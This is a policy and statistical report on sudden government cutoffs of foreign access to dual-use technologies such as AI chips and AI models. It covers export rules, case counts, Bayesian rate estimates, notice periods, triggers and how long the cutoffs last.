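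The institute had tested leading companies' models before release for years, but only because the companies volunteered them, and each new model is a new product. The request therefore withheld new access rather than revoking existing access, although a tester who had come to rely on early access would feel it as a loss. It resembles a government's refusal to renew a licence it has always renewed before.

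### Renting American chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. This was generally legal because the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had long held that cloud computing is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The agency's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the controls on shipping chips.

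The rule controls where chips are sent rather than treating their rental as an export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

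"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites, neither site reaches the limit alone. But if the operator has networked the sites to share work as a single system, all 1,000 chips count together and the operator exceeds the limit.

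Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales, but Morrison Foerster cites a clause that gives the 90 days to existing data-centre services. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Commerce cannot turn off a chip in Malaysia, so its main leverage is the operator's need to buy the next generation of chips.

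This part of the rule takes away existing access, but with too much notice to count as a sudden revocation. Anyone who followed the news had even more notice, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported by late August that officials were drafting such a rule. There is also some dispute over whether all of the earlier access was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments that served Chinese companies "contestable."

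Another part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, came with much less warning. Commerce considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. It filed the rule on 16 November, without asking for comments first, and put it into force three days later. Some shipments already on their way got 30 days' grace. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

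A Malaysian-owned data centre that could order chips without this licence on 18 November needed one the next day. Chips it had already installed kept working. The change easily meets the 30-day test. Whether it ended access depends on how fast Commerce approves applications, and two weeks is too short a period to judge that.

The rule probably came when it did because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action against the company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

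China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 25 November, China was waiting to see how strictly the United States would apply it, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Congress could go further by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use directly instead of through chip shipments. As of mid-November, the Associated Press had reported only that the House had passed the bill. If it became law, Commerce would have a much firmer basis for another order like the one in June.

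### China's plan to control the technology and not the service

During the summer, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about setting its own limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed models and *open-weight* ones, whose weights anyone can download. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

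The same sources said officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China. That worry would explain wanting stronger Chinese models, but it less obviously explains keeping foreigners from using them. The officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national-security offences, which suggests they also wanted to protect valuable know-how.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises an explanation of the draft by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the country's state broadcaster. As described there, the draft is milder than the summer talks suggested. Foreigners could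 keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and *APIs*, which let other companies' software send questions to a model. Open-source releases would get automatic licences.

Companies would face more oversight when they license or transfer the technology itself, or install it on servers abroad. This could still affect users indirectly. For instance, a Chinese company that serves European customers from a data centre in Frankfurt might need a licence to put its next model there.

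On 22 October the same account announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not give them new access. But it showed that the government expects developers to go through an official process before they publish, and the government can start using that process to block releases.

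An automatic licence is also easy to tighten. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed tiered rules that would require only a simple filing for basic open-source tools but bar developers from publicly releasing the most sensitive models. If Beijing adopted something like this, foreigners would keep the models they had but could not get the most sensitive new ones.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

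A supplier can switch off a hosted model at any time, as Anthropic did in June, because the model runs on the supplier's own computers.

To use a downloaded model, a person copies its weights, a set of large files, onto their own machine and installs software to run them. The model then runs without contacting its developer, and it would keep working if the developer went bankrupt or the developer's government banned the model. The developer can delete the original files, but users still have identical copies that they can pass on. Just Security notes that whoever holds the weights can also run the model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor.

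A government therefore has to act before the weights are released. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule deleted the framework's category for model weights. To stop an American company from sending weights abroad now, Commerce would probably need a new rule or another letter like the one to Anthropic.

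Downloading a model does not fully protect foreign users from being cut off. A bank in Jakarta that uses DeepSeek over the internet, for example, depends on both the company and Beijing. It can remove that dependence by running a downloaded copy, but a large model needs advanced chips, and an Indonesian buyer now needs an American licence for those. It could instead rent a copy of the model from an American cloud company, but then Washington could cut off its access, even though the model is Chinese.

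The copy also becomes outdated, because its abilities stay fixed after the download while newer models surpass it. A control on future releases would therefore hurt the bank slowly, which is still far better than losing its only model overnight.

### Limits that AI companies set themselves

Some foreigners cannot use American models because the companies will not serve them. OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China, but Chinese developers used its API anyway, against its terms. In late June 2024, OpenAI warned developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July, which gave those in China about two weeks before they lost access.

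In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the companies operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access, for example. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The American chip rule applied a similar ownership test 14 months later.

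No known government order required either step, so both were company withdrawals. They still matter for forecasting because companies had already cut off much of the access that a government might otherwise have revoked.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Existing access or new? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of new models | Voluntary; text unpublished | Withholds new models for a time | None to users |
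| Trusted-partner lists | In use; criteria unpublished | Withhold new models | None known |
| Request about British testing | Made in September | Withholds new models until US tests are done | None known |
| US licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Can take away existing rentals; also limits new chips | 90 days for existing rentals |
| US licences for chips to five countries | In force since 19 November | Can stop further purchases; installed chips keep working | Three days |
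| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January | Could reach existing remote use | Not yet law |
| China's controls on 23 technologies | Draft; comments closed 15 November | Mainly future transfers; online use reportedly exempt | Not known |
| OpenAI's block on China | Company rule since July 2024 | Took away existing, unauthorised use | About two weeks |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Company rule since September 2025 | Took away existing use and bars new customers | None known |

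## How often does sudden revocation happen?

Since 2000, governments have suddenly cut off a whole foreign country, or foreigners in general, from a dual-use technology at least ten times. All ten came after June 2019. Another cutoff somewhere in the world is more likely than not in the next year, but for most users the risk of losing a particular technology is about 1% a year or less.

### Which cases pass the three tests

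A case counts if a government act ended users' lawful access with no more than 30 days' notice. Orders from one government against the same kind of product within a year count as one case, so the two American steps against AI chips in 2022 count once. The main count excludes orders against named companies or people, which the table marks "Separately".

| Technology or service | Who acted | Year | Notice | Users hit | Counted? |
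|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian nuclear supplies | Supplier | 1974 | None | India's nuclear programme | Yes |
| Japanese chip chemicals | Supplier | 2019 | Three days | South Korean factories | Yes |
| American encryption software | Supplier | 2022 | None | Most organisations in Russia and Belarus | Yes |
| American AI chips | Supplier | 2022 | None | Chinese buyers | Yes |
| Nvidia's weaker AI chips | Supplier | 2023 | None | Chinese buyers | Yes |
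| Chinese gallium and similar materials | Supplier | 2024 | None | American buyers | Yes |
| US government image library | Supplier | 2025 | None known | Ukrainian account holders | Yes |
| Chinese rare earths | Supplier | 2025 | None | Buyers in all other countries | Yes |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Supplier | 2025 | None | Chinese buyers | Yes |
| American chip-design software | Supplier | 2025 | None | Chinese buyers | Yes |
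| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Supplier | 2026 | Under five hours | All foreign nationals, and Americans too | Yes |
| 59 Chinese apps | Host | 2020 | Less than a day | Users in India | Yes |
| Facebook and Twitter | Host | 2022 | None | Users in Russia | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Host | 2023 | None | Users in Italy | Yes |
| X | Host | 2024 | About a day | Users in Brazil | Yes |
| 26 platforms | Host | 2025 | Seven days | Users in Nepal | Yes |
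| Grok, two bans | Host | 2026 | None known | Users in Indonesia and Malaysia | Yes, twice |
| American parts | Supplier | 2018 | None | ZTE | Separately |
| American parts and software | Supplier | 2019 | One day | Huawei | Separately |
| Microsoft email | Supplier | 2025 | Unknown | One court official | Separately |
| American web registry | Supplier | 2026 | Days | Autistici/Inventati | Separately |
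| Chinese dual-use goods | Supplier | 2026 | None | 51 listed organisations | Separately |
| American nuclear fuel | Supplier | 1980 | About two years | India | No, long notice |
| GPS accuracy | Supplier | 1991 | Long-standing policy | Civilians worldwide | No, signal stayed on |
| Images of Afghanistan | Supplier | 2001 | None known | Other buyers | No, a purchase |
| Chinese rare earths | Supplier | 2010 | None known | Japanese buyers | No, order unconfirmed |
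| Business software | Supplier | 2024 | 92 and 93 days | Russian government and companies | No, long notice |
| China's October controls | Supplier | 2025 | Up to 53 days | Few | No, mostly suspended first |
| Images of the Middle East | Supplier | 2026 | None known | Mainly media and researchers | No, a request |
| Software for the ICC | Supplier | 2026 | Six months | The court | No, licensed |
| Chips for five countries | Supplier | 2026 | Three days | Buyers without American owners | Too early to tell |
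| Rented American chips | Supplier | 2026 | 90 days | Chinese companies | No, long notice |
| TikTok and WeChat | Host | 2020 | Two days | Nobody | No, courts stopped it |
| Kaspersky updates | Host | 2024 | 101 days | American customers | No, long notice |
| TikTok | Host | 2025 | 270 days | American users | No, long notice |
| DeepSeek | Host | 2025 | None known | New users in Italy and South Korea | No, existing copies worked |
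| GitHub | Unclear | 2019 | None | Users in Iran, Syria and Crimea | No, no new order |
| Adobe | Company | 2019 | Three weeks | Few Venezuelans, if any | No, called off |
| Western software | Company | 2022 | Little or none | Mainly new Russian customers | No |
| Images of Gaza | Company | 2023 | None known | Image customers | No |
| OpenAI's API | Company | 2024 | About two weeks | Developers in China | No |
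| Microsoft services | Company | 2025 | None known | Nayara | No |
| Microsoft cloud and AI | Company | 2025 | None known | Israel's defence ministry | No |
| Anthropic's models | Company | 2025 | None known | Firms with Chinese owners | No |

Eleven supplier-side cutoffs meet the criteria, ten of them since the start of 2000. Seven host-side bans also meet the criteria, but they are only examples from a far larger number of such bans.

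Looser definitions raise the number of supplier-side cases since 2000 from 10 to 12 if they include the 2001 purchase of Afghan images and the 2026 request to Planet Labs, and to 18 if they also include the six company withdrawals from 2022 onwards. The count of 18 suits a business that only cares whether its service keeps working, while the count of 10 suits anyone forecasting government orders. The government's request about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 doesn't count under any definition because nobody lost access.

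The 30-day threshold matters much less. Raising it to 100 days would add only the European and American bans on business software so far.

### Turning the count into a probability

Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a usable rate when there are many events. If there have been none, the result is zero, which is too low because a government that has never cut off access to a technology might still do so next year.

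The traditional correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. But the rule needs separate trials, and time is continuous, so the estimate depends on how the period is divided. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the past decade counts as one trial, but 48% if each year counts as one.

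The solution is to treat time as continuous. Suppose cutoffs occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and one cutoff does not make another more likely. The chance of no cutoff in t years is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster starts with a *prior*, a set of weights assigned to the possible rates before looking at the record. The *Jeffreys prior* weights each rate by 1/√λ, which favours low rates only weakly.

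A record of k events in T years changes those weights. Rates that would make the record likely gain weight and the others lose it, so the new weights are proportional to λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) over them gives the chance of no cutoff in the next t years, and subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one:

1 − (T/(T+t))^(k+0.5)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding half an event to the count. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) justifies this prior by noting that it gives consistent answers whether one estimates the rate of events or the average time between them. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding a whole event when the observation period is fixed, which gives somewhat higher probabilities.

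The United States has not withdrawn accurate civilian GPS from foreigners generally in the 26.6 years since May 2000. With k = 0, T = 26.6 and t = 1, the chance of a withdrawal in the next year is 1 − (26.6/27.6)^0.5, or about 1.8%. Sevilla and Erdil's version gives 3.6%. The choice of prior can double the estimate when there have been no events, but it makes little difference with ten events in 26.9 years, for which the two methods give 32% and 33%.

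The *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were 3/T, a record with no events would have only about a 5% chance of occurring, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with it. For GPS the bound is 3/26.6, or about 11% a year. The zero-event formula in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* implies the same bound under a uniform prior, which gives every rate the same weight. The Jeffreys prior gives a tighter bound of about 7%. The 1.8% estimate is consistent with the 11% bound, but quoting 11% as the expected risk would overstate it by a factor of about six.

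Both calculations use only the length of the record. In May 2001, after one year without a cutoff, the same formula would have given a 29% chance of losing accurate GPS within a year, even though President Clinton had recently promised to leave it on. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs poorly when the record is short but there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Today's GPS estimate is probably also too high, because the newer satellites cannot produce the old error.

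### Three rates that people confuse

Ten supplier-side cutoffs have occurred in the 26.9 years since the start of 2000. That is 0.37 a year, or a 32% chance that some government will cut off foreign access in the next year. Counting only from July 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chip chemicals, raises the estimate to 70%. That calculation leaves out the Japanese case, as Sevilla and Erdil advise, because a period chosen to begin with an event is certain to contain it. The 70% estimate is the better guide for now, since the dispute between the United States and China that produced most of these cutoffs continues.

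A company that depends on one technology needs a rate per technology. Of the ten cutoffs since 2000, three hit AI chips, and one each hit encryption, imagery, design software, chip chemicals, rare earths, gallium and AI models. GPS, the ninth technology counted, had no cutoff. If foreigners had access to AI models from late 2022 and to the other eight technologies from about 2000, the total is 218 technology-years of access, and the rate is 4.6% per technology per year.

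That rate is probably too high, because rare earths and chip chemicals are on the list only because somebody restricted them. Encryption, GPS and satellite imagery would belong in any history of dual-use exports, even if nobody had cut off access. Those three technologies had two cutoffs in about 80 technology-years, or 2.5% a year.

One customer's risk is lower still when a government cuts off customers selectively. The American image library that Ukraine lost access to in 2025 has run since 2011, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). If 55 partner countries had each used it for 15 years, one known cutoff in 825 country-years would put each country's risk at about 0.12% a year. The risk would be higher if many partners joined late.

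| Question | Events | Exposure | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a supplier government cut off anyone from any of these technologies? | 10 | 26.9 calendar years | 0.37 cutoffs, or a 32% chance of at least one |
| Will a supplier government cut off at least some foreigners from a given technology? | 10 | 218 technology-years | 4.6% |
| The same, for encryption, GPS and imagery only | 2 | About 80 technology-years | 2.5% |
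| Will a given partner country lose the American image library? | 1 | About 825 country-years | 0.12% |

The highest rate in the table is about 300 times the lowest.

The rate also depends on the user's country. Four American cutoffs have targeted China since 2000. China's exposure totals about 160 technology-years across six technologies, excluding the materials it supplies and the American AI models it could not lawfully use, so the rate is 2.5% a year for each technology. Two cutoffs, China's rare-earth licences and the order against Anthropic, affected Britain in 218 technology-years, a rate of 0.9% a year.

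Both British losses came from orders that covered every foreign country. Such orders remove the protection a customer normally gets from being one of many. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and all of them lost access on the same night.

The rate of revocation per user usually can't be calculated. Tech Monitor put GitHub's membership at about 31 million developers around the time of GitHub's 2019 restrictions, but calculating a rate would also require the missing number of restricted accounts.

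All three rates are higher for host-side bans. Some government will almost certainly block a foreign app next year. Governments blocked Facebook 31 times in 2025, so at most 16% of the world's roughly 195 countries blocked it, and fewer if some did so more than once.

### What the larger databases count

The Global Sanctions Data Base, a public record of sanctions since 1950, is much more systematic than a list of well-known cases. Its fourth release (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,547 cases up to the end of 2023. The number of sanctions in force grew by 31% in 2021, 25% in 2022 and 23% in 2023, partly because governments lifted very few old ones.

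These figures do not show that users were losing access at the same pace. The database includes travel bans, arms embargoes and financial restrictions, and a travel ban, for example, does not cut off access to software. One official document or media report can be enough for a case to be included, and Yalcin and colleagues warn against treating an increase in cases as a proportional increase in economic impact. Sanctions can also ban trade that was not taking place. Six of the ten supplier-side cutoffs since 2000 happened after the last year the database covers.

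Sanctions have multiplied, but so have the trading relationships they could affect. About 82% of all possible pairs of countries traded with each other in 2023, up from 40% in 1950, according to Duck of Minerva's *Today's sanctions aren't special. They're just keeping up* (2026). Trade sanctions affected about 5% of pairs in 2023, down from more than 14% thirty years earlier. On this measure, the risk that a trading relationship comes under a trade sanction has fallen since the 1990s.

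That result depends on which trade data are used. An earlier version of Niemeier's article used different trade figures and found that trade sanctions had risen from about 5% of relationships in the mid-twentieth century to 8.5% in 2014. Estimates for sanctions of every kind differ even more. Niemeier estimates that a quarter of country pairs are under some sanction, while a research review quoted by Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025) puts it at 12%, though both use the same database. This may be because Niemeier counts a pair if either country sanctions the other, while the review counts each direction separately.

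The Entity List covers the right kind of goods, but it lists organisations rather than cutoffs. The US government added an average of 110 names a year from 2017 to 2019 and 507 a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. It added 183 in 2025, down from 523 in 2024.

Yet 2025 had four supplier-side cutoffs, more than in any other year, and three of them were American. None of those three involved the Entity List, so a forecaster who relied on the list would have concluded that the United States was cutting off fewer foreigners.

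A new listing does not always mean that a company has lost access either, since some listed companies never bought American technology. A single rule can also change how many organisations are restricted without adding any names to the list. The September 2025 rule covering companies at least half owned by listed firms might have raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from roughly 1,300 to more than 20,000, according to an estimate cited by CNAS. The government later suspended the rule.

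### Forgotten, hidden and linked cases

A list built from known cases tends to overstate the rate of sudden cutoffs. Suppose foreigners had also had access to another 20 dual-use technologies, such as machine tools and infrared cameras, since 2000 without a sudden cutoff. Adding those 538 technology-years would lower the rate per technology from 4.6% to 1.3%.

However, the estimate could also be too low, because some cutoffs may have stayed secret. At least four of the ten cutoffs began with unpublished letters from the US Commerce Department. These became known quickly because they affected large companies with many customers, but a small supplier of specialised sensors might get a similar letter and say nothing. If there were four other cutoffs that stayed secret, the rate would rise from 4.6% to 6.4%.

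Even public measures are easy to miss. The second release of the Global Sanctions Data Base added 306 sanctions from before 2016 that the first had left out, and only 75 from the following years. Older technology cutoffs are probably missing from the count too, which may explain some of the apparent surge since 2019.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why all ten cutoffs came after June 2019. If the rate had been constant since 2000 and the cutoffs were independent, the probability of this would be about one in 400,000. But the cutoffs were not all independent. Six belong to the technology dispute between the United States and China and two to the war in Ukraine, while the Japanese controls and the order against Anthropic were separate episodes. Counting four episodes instead of ten cutoffs raises the probability to about one in 170, which is still low enough to suggest that governments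 have become more willing to cut off foreign access.

Treating linked cutoffs as independent also makes the estimate look too precise. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) describes how to calculate a range of plausible rates using the Jeffreys prior. For ten independent events in 26.9 years, the 90% range is 0.22 to 0.61 a year, so the upper end is just under three times the lower one. For four episodes, the range is 0.06 to 0.31 a year, and the upper end is about five times the lower one.

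Additions to the Entity List are clustered in the same way. From 2022 to 2024, the government added an average of 507 names a year, of which 243 were Russian organisations. In 2025 it added no Russian organisations, because President Trump was trying to negotiate a peace deal. An average over the whole period would therefore misrepresent both 2022–2024 and 2025.

It is therefore better to forecast disputes first, then the cutoffs within each one. Four new episodes since 2000 imply about a 15% chance that a different kind of dispute will lead to a cutoff next year. In the US-China dispute, five more cutoffs followed the first in just over four years, which implies a 68% chance of another next year if relations stay as they have been.

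The same link makes several cutoffs at once more likely. China has suspended its October 2025 controls and its gallium ban, and both suspensions expire in January 2027. If each suspension had an independent 20% chance of lapsing, the chance of both lapsing would be 4%. But if the trade talks collapsed, both suspensions would probably end, so the chance of losing both could be close to 20%.

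## How much warning is there, what triggers a cutoff, and how long does it last?

Supplier governments ordered 11 of the 18 sudden revocations counted so far, and host governments ordered the other seven. In 15 of the 18, users had less than a day's notice or no recorded notice, and nobody had more than a week. Half of the cutoffs ended within 100 days, but most of the others have lasted about three years or longer.

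### Which legal tools give users time

A revocation counts as sudden only if it came with 30 days' notice or less, so looking at the 18 sudden cases alone would make short notice seem universal. The table therefore also includes slower orders and orders against named organisations.

| Legal tool | Orders | Notice to existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | AI chips in 2022 and 2023, the H20, design software, Anthropic's models | None in law; under five hours in practice for Fable 5 |
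| Published export rule | Encryption, gallium and rare earths; Japanese chemicals; rented chips | None; three days; 90 days |
| Trade listing or denial order | ZTE, Huawei, 51 organisations listed by China | None to one day |
| Sanctions on a named person or body | Autistici/Inventati; Karim Khan; the ICC | Days; unknown; six months |
| Sanctions on a type of software | European and American bans for Russia | 93 and 92 days |
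| Decision to end a government's own help | Canadian nuclear cooperation, US image library | None known |
| Block by a ministry, court or regulator | India, Russia, Italy, Brazil, Nepal, Indonesia, Malaysia | None to seven days |
| Commerce Department ban at home | Kaspersky | 101 days for updates |
| Act of Congress | TikTok; nuclear fuel for India | 270 days; about two years |

Almost all orders gave existing users either about a week's notice or less, or about three months' notice or more. China planned 30 to 53 days' notice for much of its October 2025 package, but suspended those measures before they took effect.

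Notice is often short partly because one department can write a letter in an afternoon, while a statute has to pass both chambers of Congress. Governments also choose short notice to stop buyers from stockpiling and sanctioned organisations from moving their money.

Governments tend to allow more time when their own companies or citizens have to adjust. European software firms had Russian contracts to wind up, and Congress wanted ByteDance to sell TikTok, which would take more than a week. India's app ban is the clearest exception. It cut off the country's own residents in less than a day, but it followed a deadly border clash.

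### Could users see the order coming?

Short notice matters more because users can rarely tell in advance what they are about to lose. Only three of the 18 cutoffs followed a public notice that named both the product and a date. Brazil gave X 24 hours to appoint a representative, and Nepal gave platforms seven days to register. In October 2023, a published rule gave Nvidia's customers in China 30 days' grace, but a letter ended the grace period after six days.

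In two other cases the same government had already restricted something very similar. The Commerce Department had stopped exports of two sets of Nvidia chips before it stopped exports of the H20, and it closed the encryption exception to the Russian state about a week before closing it to private Russian firms.

Most of the remaining cutoffs came during an open dispute, which is a weaker warning. When President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, carmakers could expect China to retaliate, but they had little reason to expect it to require export licences for magnets two days later.

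The signs before the order against Anthropic were, if anything, reassuring. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had made government review of new models voluntary. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the order a reversal. Officials telephoned Anthropic that Friday, but the call gave its customers no warning.

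Public threats are also unreliable because governments often don't carry them out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. They imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Some of the 845 came without a threat, so at least 40% of threats did not lead to sanctions.

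Many of those threats worked. In 262 cases, the target gave way or settled before any sanctions began. A threat that works doesn't lead to a cutoff, so it isn't counted here, which helps explain why the cutoffs that were counted had so little warning.

A threat is also useful only to a government that wants a concession. The US imposed the 2022 chip controls to deny China computing power, and threatening them first would only have helped Chinese firms stockpile. TIES may capture such controls poorly because it defines sanctions as attempts to change a country's behaviour. It also includes tariffs and aid cuts, so the 40% is only a rough guide to threats to cut off technology.

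### Triggers, official and apparent

The table sorts the 18 cutoffs by the event that most likely prompted them.

| Apparent trigger | Cases | How long access was lost |
|---|---|---|
| War, invasion or border clash (4) | Encryption for Russia and Belarus, Ukraine's image library, India's app ban, Russia's block on Facebook and Twitter | Five days for Ukraine; no known end for the others |
| Weapons test (1) | Canadian nuclear supplies to India | 36 years |
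| Suspected military use or breach of the law (5) | AI chips in 2022 and 2023, the H20, X in Brazil, 26 platforms in Nepal | 4, 38 and 96 days; two sets of chips still restricted |
| Trade or diplomatic bargaining (4) | Japanese chemicals, gallium, rare earths, design software | 40 days, 11 months, and three years and eight months; rare earths still restricted |
| Safety or privacy finding (4) | Anthropic's models, ChatGPT, Grok twice | 12 to 28 days |

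In at least five cases, the official reason is disputed or differs from the likely trigger. India cited data security, Russia cited bias against its state media, and Japan cited lost trust and weak South Korean export controls. American officials stopped H20 exports on security grounds, then later agreed to allow them as part of a deal. For Anthropic's models, the letter cited foreign military intelligence, while officials mostly talked about Amazon's jailbreak report.

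If the table used official reasons instead, it would attribute eight cases rather than five to suspected military use or lawbreaking, and two rather than four to war. The law probably encourages officials to cite suspected military use, because they have to cite that risk to use the military-intelligence provision behind the Anthropic letter.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points to a third possible trigger in the Anthropic case, the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with the company. The Amazon report explains the timing better, because it was one day old and the quarrel was months old by June.

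Cutoffs based on safety findings may become easier to anticipate. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Customers currently have no threshold to watch, but they would have one if officials adopted such a scale and published the score at which they would act.

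### Why unfinished cutoffs matter

Suppose two app blocks begin on the same day, one lasting a week and the other ten years. A researcher who checks after a year and averages only the finished blocks will conclude that blocks last a week.

The same thing happens with the real cases. Twelve of the 18 cutoffs had ended by early December 2026, and their median length was about a month. The other six have no known end, although the encryption limits were last confirmed to be in force in January 2025. The median for all 18 is between 96 days (the H20 cutoff) and about 11 months (the gallium ban). That range won't change no matter when the six end, because each has already lasted longer than the gallium ban.

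The result depends on what counts as an ending. These figures treat the H20 cutoff as ending the day officials promised licences, and Japan's as ending the day it formally lifted its controls. Japan had approved a first shipment after about a month, and using that date would lower the midpoint to between 40 and 96 days.

Cutoffs that end at all tend to end early. Six ended within 30 days and three more within 100 days. Of the nine that lasted longer than 100 days, only one ended within a year.

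### What larger datasets show about duration

Sanctions in general last longer than technology cutoffs. In TIES, the average case with a known end lasted 2.43 years. About half of those cases ended within a year, compared with 10 of the 12 finished technology cutoffs. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their average is too low because it omits ongoing cases. But they also overstate the length of some short cases, because they date the end of an abandoned threat to a year after the last news report about it.

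Choosing famous cases creates the opposite problem, making cutoffs look longer than they usually are. Sanctions lasted 6.4 years on average in an older dataset that concentrated on prominent cases, and Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that focus. Nearly all the technology cutoffs counted here made international news, so the count probably misses some short, obscure ones.

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Data Base to compare sanctions that have ended. Those that began in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, while those that began in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. Much of that fall may be due to the data stopping in 2023, because a finished sanction from 2015 cannot have lasted more than about eight years, whereas one from 1955 could have lasted for decades.

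They also found that 95% of sanctions begun in the 2020s were still in place. Ten of the 16 technology cutoffs begun in the 2020s have ended, but most of the difference comes from when each group was counted. At the end of 2023, five of the six technology cutoffs begun by then were still in force, all except Italy's block on ChatGPT.

Nine of the ten cutoffs since the start of 2024 have ended, compared with three of the eight before that. The recent ones have had less time to end, so elapsed time can't explain the change. Poor records might explain some of it, because people forget a four-day block from 2012 more easily than a permanent one. But governments have also become more willing to lift cutoffs in exchange for concessions, as the United States and China did in 2025.

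### What makes a cutoff short

The legal tool used for a cutoff seems to affect how long it lasts as well as how much warning there is. *A Story of Institutional Misfit*, a study of American sanctions, argues that sanctions made by law outlast those made by executive order because Congress finds it hard to repeal laws. Commerce's letters show a similar pattern. The three restrictions it imposed by letter alone, on the H20, design software and Anthropic's models, all ended within 100 days. The two sets of chip controls that it also wrote into a public rule are still in force, though it has eased them.

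The evidence from the two American statutes is mixed. Nuclear trade with India stayed closed for about 28 years, as the theory predicts, but TikTok was offline for only 14 hours because the president declined to enforce the law.

Clear conditions also help end a cutoff sooner. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) covers 399 sanctions cases, of which governments had lifted more than 73% by 2018. Sanctions ended sooner when the government had stated what the target must do, and took longer to end when it changed its goals along the way. The short bans on X, ChatGPT and Grok fit this pattern. Anthropic's case was just as short even though the original letter set no conditions, and the two sides worked them out in daily talks.

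Cutoffs often end gradually. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) criticises earlier research for missing the back and forth between easing, stagnation and renewed pressure. For example, this report counts China's gallium ban as finished after 11 months, but the ban is only suspended until 27 January 2027 and could return the next day.

Other researchers separate cases where the target complies from cases where the sanctioning government gives up. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) found that the two have different causes. Felbermayr and colleagues report that governments are more likely to give up on trade and travel sanctions than on other kinds.

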